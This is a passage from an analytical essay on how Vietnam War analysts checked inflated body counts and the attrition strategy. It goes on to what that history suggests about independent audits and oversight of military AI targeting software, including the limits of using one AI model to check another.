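| Americans attacked a position they already knew about | 3 | 15 | 891 |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 | 5 | 40 |
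| Both sides were surprised | 4 | 2 | 11 |

The analysts judged that the enemy had the initiative in the first four rows. These rows cover 79 percent of the fights in the earlier sample and 68 percent in the later one, along with 77 percent of the enemy dead. Of all the enemy dead, 63 percent died in attacks and ambushes that the enemy could have called off. Another 14 percent died when Americans walked into prepared positions, and some of these enemy soldiers could perhaps have slipped away beforehand.

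One weakness of the samples is that S.L.A. Marshall, a military writer whom historians later accused of inventing evidence about the Second World War, compiled some of the 1966 accounts. But an army study of a different set of battles found that the enemy had started 88 percent of them, so the result does not depend on Marshall. A more serious problem is that the samples overrepresent big battles, because those are the ones people write about in detail. An average of seven Americans died in each of the 68 fights, compared with about two per contact in the region around Saigon. The samples also provide little evidence about men killed by bombs and shells away from infantry fights. The finding is therefore solid for sizeable ground battles but less certain for enemy losses as a whole.

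### Ten years to win

In March 1967 Westmoreland asked for up to 200,000 more troops. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b* reproduces the calculation that Enthoven's office made in reply. Intelligence agencies thought the enemy could replace 3,265 losses a week indefinitely. With all the extra troops and enemy losses at the unusually high rate of early 1967, the enemy would lose 3,696 a week, 431 more than it could replace. The office concluded that eliminating the enemy would take more than ten years. Dividing the command's own estimate of enemy strength, 292,000, by 431 a week gives about thirteen years.

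At the average rate for 1966, the same enlarged force would inflict only 2,460 losses a week, and the enemy force would never shrink. Even that estimate was too high, because the office had assumed enemy losses would rise in proportion to American strength. But during 1966 American forces had grown by 23 percent and enemy losses by only 13 percent.

The argument is persuasive because it holds even if the reported losses were accurate. If units were exaggerating, attrition was further from working than the calculation implied. Enthoven also thought the enemy could probably hold its losses to about 2,000 a week by fighting less, whatever the size of the American force.

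The analysts' next attempt, in September 1968, was weaker. They compared monthly deaths with the number of enemy attacks and allied operations over two and a half years. Enemy attacks accounted for 84 percent of the variation in enemy deaths and 87 percent in American deaths. Large allied operations that made contact with the enemy accounted for no more than 10 percent of the variation in either.

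The Army Staff in Washington correctly replied that the two measures were not comparable. An allied operation counted once even if it met the enemy twelve times, while each enemy attack counted separately. Such a crude measure of allied activity would track deaths poorly no matter who held the initiative. The analysts themselves had called the result tentative.

In January 1970 the analysts repeated the comparison for the 17 months since the 1968 offensives and got a different answer. Enemy attacks now accounted for only 22 percent of the variation in American deaths, while allied operations accounted for 66 percent of the variation in enemy deaths. They concluded that the initiative had probably been shifting to the Americans. The method still had the flaw the army had pointed out, and 17 months is a short period. But the analysts published a result that favoured the commanders they had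 been criticising, which is some evidence that they were not just looking for evidence against those commanders.

### Why the finding changed little

The army was already familiar with the finding, which had not been hidden. Thayer's collection records that senior officers often said they could not find the enemy when he did not want to fight. On 4 May 1967, Enthoven complained to McNamara that Westmoreland's headquarters had left this out of its reasoning about troop numbers, and urged McNamara to raise the issue.

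McNamara and Johnson had to approve any increase in troops, so on that question the analysis reached the people who made the decision. That summer Johnson set a ceiling of 525,000, when Westmoreland's larger request would have meant about 670,000. The analysis was only part of the reason. Johnson also wanted to avoid calling up the reserves, which a bigger increase would probably have required. Westmoreland largely decided how to use the troops. He did not answer to Enthoven, and the large sweeps in search of the enemy continued. The Analysis Report stated on its first page that it was not an official publication, so commanders did not have to act on it.

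The army also had a reasonable case for carrying on. In the later sample, the enemy lost more than 11 men for every American killed when it attacked prepared American positions. The Army Staff added that large operations captured food, disrupted bases and kept big enemy units away from the villages, which body counts did not measure. These benefits were real, but they did not bring the crossover point any closer.

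The analysts criticized attrition, but they repeated an error they had found in others by recommending a tactic on the basis of its reported kills. In June 1967 they proposed replacing many large sweeps with small hidden patrols that called in artillery and aircraft. Marine patrols of this kind had reported 36 enemy losses for each of their own, compared with fewer than 7 in conventional operations. The analysts projected that wider use of patrols could raise enemy losses by 40 percent. The Army Staff pointed out that a few men watching from a distance cannot count the dead under a bombardment. The evidence also came from only about 140 marine and Australian patrols a month, while the plan called for 13,000. With so many more patrols, the easy targets might have run out, and the enemy would have learned to look for the patrols.

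### What a good check needs

The study of firefights succeeded partly because its evidence came from outside the system it was checking. The accounts were written to describe battles, and no officer's promotion depended on whether they recorded an ambush or an assault. The analysts could also read the accounts themselves instead of a summary, and they saw why this mattered when they turned to the command's reports on 77 operations in 1966. In those reports, the command claimed 9,458 enemy killed or captured but described only 38 percent of these losses well enough for anyone to tell how they had happened.

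A separate source for checking a figure can be quite simple. *The War in Numbers* notes that in the early 1960s, figures for captured weapons were much more reliable than those for enemy losses. But McNamara and General Paul Harkins, the American commander at the time, were also pressing hardest for statistics that showed progress, and officials who want good news are badly placed to commission a check on it. Even Enthoven's office had some stake in its results, since it had spent years helping McNamara hold down requests for troops. Printing the army's rebuttals partly remedied this.

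A random audit would have met most of these needs. Suppose the air force claims to have hit 20,000 trucks, and inspectors with no connection to the squadrons pick 100 claims at random, visit the sites and confirm 40. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 30 and 50 percent, or 6,000 to 10,000 trucks. Inspecting 400 claims would halve the margin. Unlike the CIA's flat discount on truck claims, this estimate would rest on a measured error rate. Inspectors could also sample gunship and fighter claims separately to show a commander which were more reliable.

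The method fails if the inspectors cannot reach the wrecks. Suppose they reach only 50 of the 100 sites and confirm 20 claims. The share of true claims could then be anywhere from 20 percent, if every unchecked claim was false, to 70 percent, if every one was true. That puts the estimate between 4,000 and 14,000 trucks, even before allowing for chance in the choice of sites. It would be risky to assume that the other 50 sites resemble these, because the places inspectors cannot reach are likely to be the most heavily defended, where crews had the least time to look. In Laos, the enemy might also have towed a wreck away before anyone arrived.

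An audit is also poor at catching rare errors. If one target in a hundred on an AI-generated list is wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. A sample of 100 with no errors would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, or 30 wrong targets on a list of 1,000. Armed forces could use audits to decide whether to trust a system, but they would still have to check each target before attacking it. An audit of the list also would not reveal the real targets the software had missed.

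### Who checks military AI

The Pentagon already has an office designed to be independent in this way. In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee weapons tests in realistic conditions and report to both Congress and the secretary of defense. The director does not buy the weapons and has a legal right to the test records. A major weapon cannot normally enter full production until the director has reported on it, but a bad report does not by itself stop production.

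In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut by about half, to some 45 people, and said this would remove duplicated work. The armed services can still test their own systems, but the organisation that wants a system then also judges it. Even at full strength, the office was better suited to testing missiles that stay the same for years than software that engineers change every few weeks.

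The civilian-harm specialists, who did not assess the school in Minab, are another possible check. The Pentagon expanded their work under a 2022 plan, then began dismantling the programme in 2025.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but this review generally does not cover decision support systems such as Maven. The main safeguard for those systems is the officer's approval, and that safeguard failed in Minab.

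In July 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argued mainly that the Pentagon should adopt decision support software faster, but one of their proposals would also help check that software. They recommended that the Pentagon's chief AI office fund data and evaluation teams at the major military commands, staffed with people who know what has worked in industry, universities and the armed forces. These teams would be close to the raw records, and commanders could act on the teams' findings.

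The weakness is that the same teams would help develop and deploy the software, so they would have a stake in its success. A command could give the evaluation to a separate group that reports to someone else. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also found that much of the information such software needs is in slides and spreadsheets kept by individual units. Collecting it in one place would help auditors as much as the software. The two also want commands to try new tools during real operations, so that engineers can see how the tools perform under pressure. But Maven's first trial with the 18th Airborne Corps, in 2020, went rather badly, and a bad trial does much less harm in an exercise than in a war.

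### Using AI to check AI

Armed forces with too few inspectors to check thousands of targets will be tempted to have a second AI system check the first. This can work if the second system uses different evidence. If both rely on the same outdated database, the second is likely to miss the first one's errors.

Suppose a list of 100 targets contains 10 errors, and a checking program catches 80 percent of the errors that don't come from data it relies on. If none of the 10 come from that data, the program catches 8 and 2 remain. But if 5 come from a database the program also uses, it misses those 5 and catches 4 of the others, so 6 remain. A third program that used the same database would also miss the 5 shared errors.

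Models from different companies can also make similar mistakes. In a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. The study used ordinary test questions rather than target files, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as two independent opinions. The public information that Central Command has added to Maven is a more promising check than a second model, but a person still has to be responsible for acting when that information contradicts the database.

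### Would better numbers have changed the war?

A critic could accept all of this and still say it hardly matters, because the United States lost in Vietnam through politics and strategy. South Vietnam's government was weak, North Vietnam was willing to accept enormous losses, and the American public would not support the war forever. On this view, an accurate body count would have helped Westmoreland understand the war better, but he still could not have won it.

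Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, makes a version of this argument, drawing on Daddis's *No Sure Victory*. Westmoreland's headquarters collected more than 180 metrics. Askonas thinks the body count was accurate to within 15 or 20 percent at the headquarters level, though the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. He thinks the larger mistake was misjudging how many losses the enemy would accept and how well it could control them.

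In his history of the truck campaign, Nalty lists poor information about the trail as only one of several reasons the bombing did little more than inconvenience the enemy. Better information would not have removed the others he lists, which are the jungle, the limits of the technology, and North Vietnam's resilience and control over the pace of the fighting.

Enthoven would have agreed with much of this. In his draft memorandum of May 1967, he described the war as a race between building a South Vietnamese nation and losing American public support. He thought more American troops would slow the nation-building and speed up the loss of support. His figures were a good reason to doubt that killing more of the enemy would win the war, although the figures were not enough to win it themselves.

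So the objection that better metrics would not have won the war is probably right, but they might have helped to end it sooner or keep it smaller. About two-thirds of the 58,000 Americans who died in Vietnam died after 1967, as did a far larger number of Vietnamese. Even that benefit is uncertain, because leaders do not always act on what they know. In his memoir, *In Retrospect*, McNamara recalls recommending an increase from 179,000 to 368,000 troops while warning that it probably would not tightly limit enemy operations. He hoped the increase would help bring Hanoi to negotiate.

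Some critics conclude that armed forces should rely less on central statistics. In *Embracing the Fog of War*, a 2012 study for the research organisation RAND, Ben Connable argued that such statistics suit counterinsurgency badly because conditions differ widely between districts and the data are often wrong or missing. He proposed that each level of command write an assessment of its own area, using whatever evidence made sense there, and that higher headquarters pass these accounts upward with their own. This would preserve the doubts and local details that a total leaves out. But officers can slant written accounts too, as happened when the 1963 estimate of South Vietnam's prospects was softened.

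Judgement without numbers also has a poor record. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about people's health and behaviour with those made by formula. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, and the experts did clearly better in only a small minority of the studies. Researchers in those fields could usually find out later which predictions had been right, which is much harder in a war. Still, officers in Vietnam had known for years that the enemy could avoid battle, and many kept planning for attrition. What this meant for attrition became clear only after a count of 56 fights and a simple calculation.
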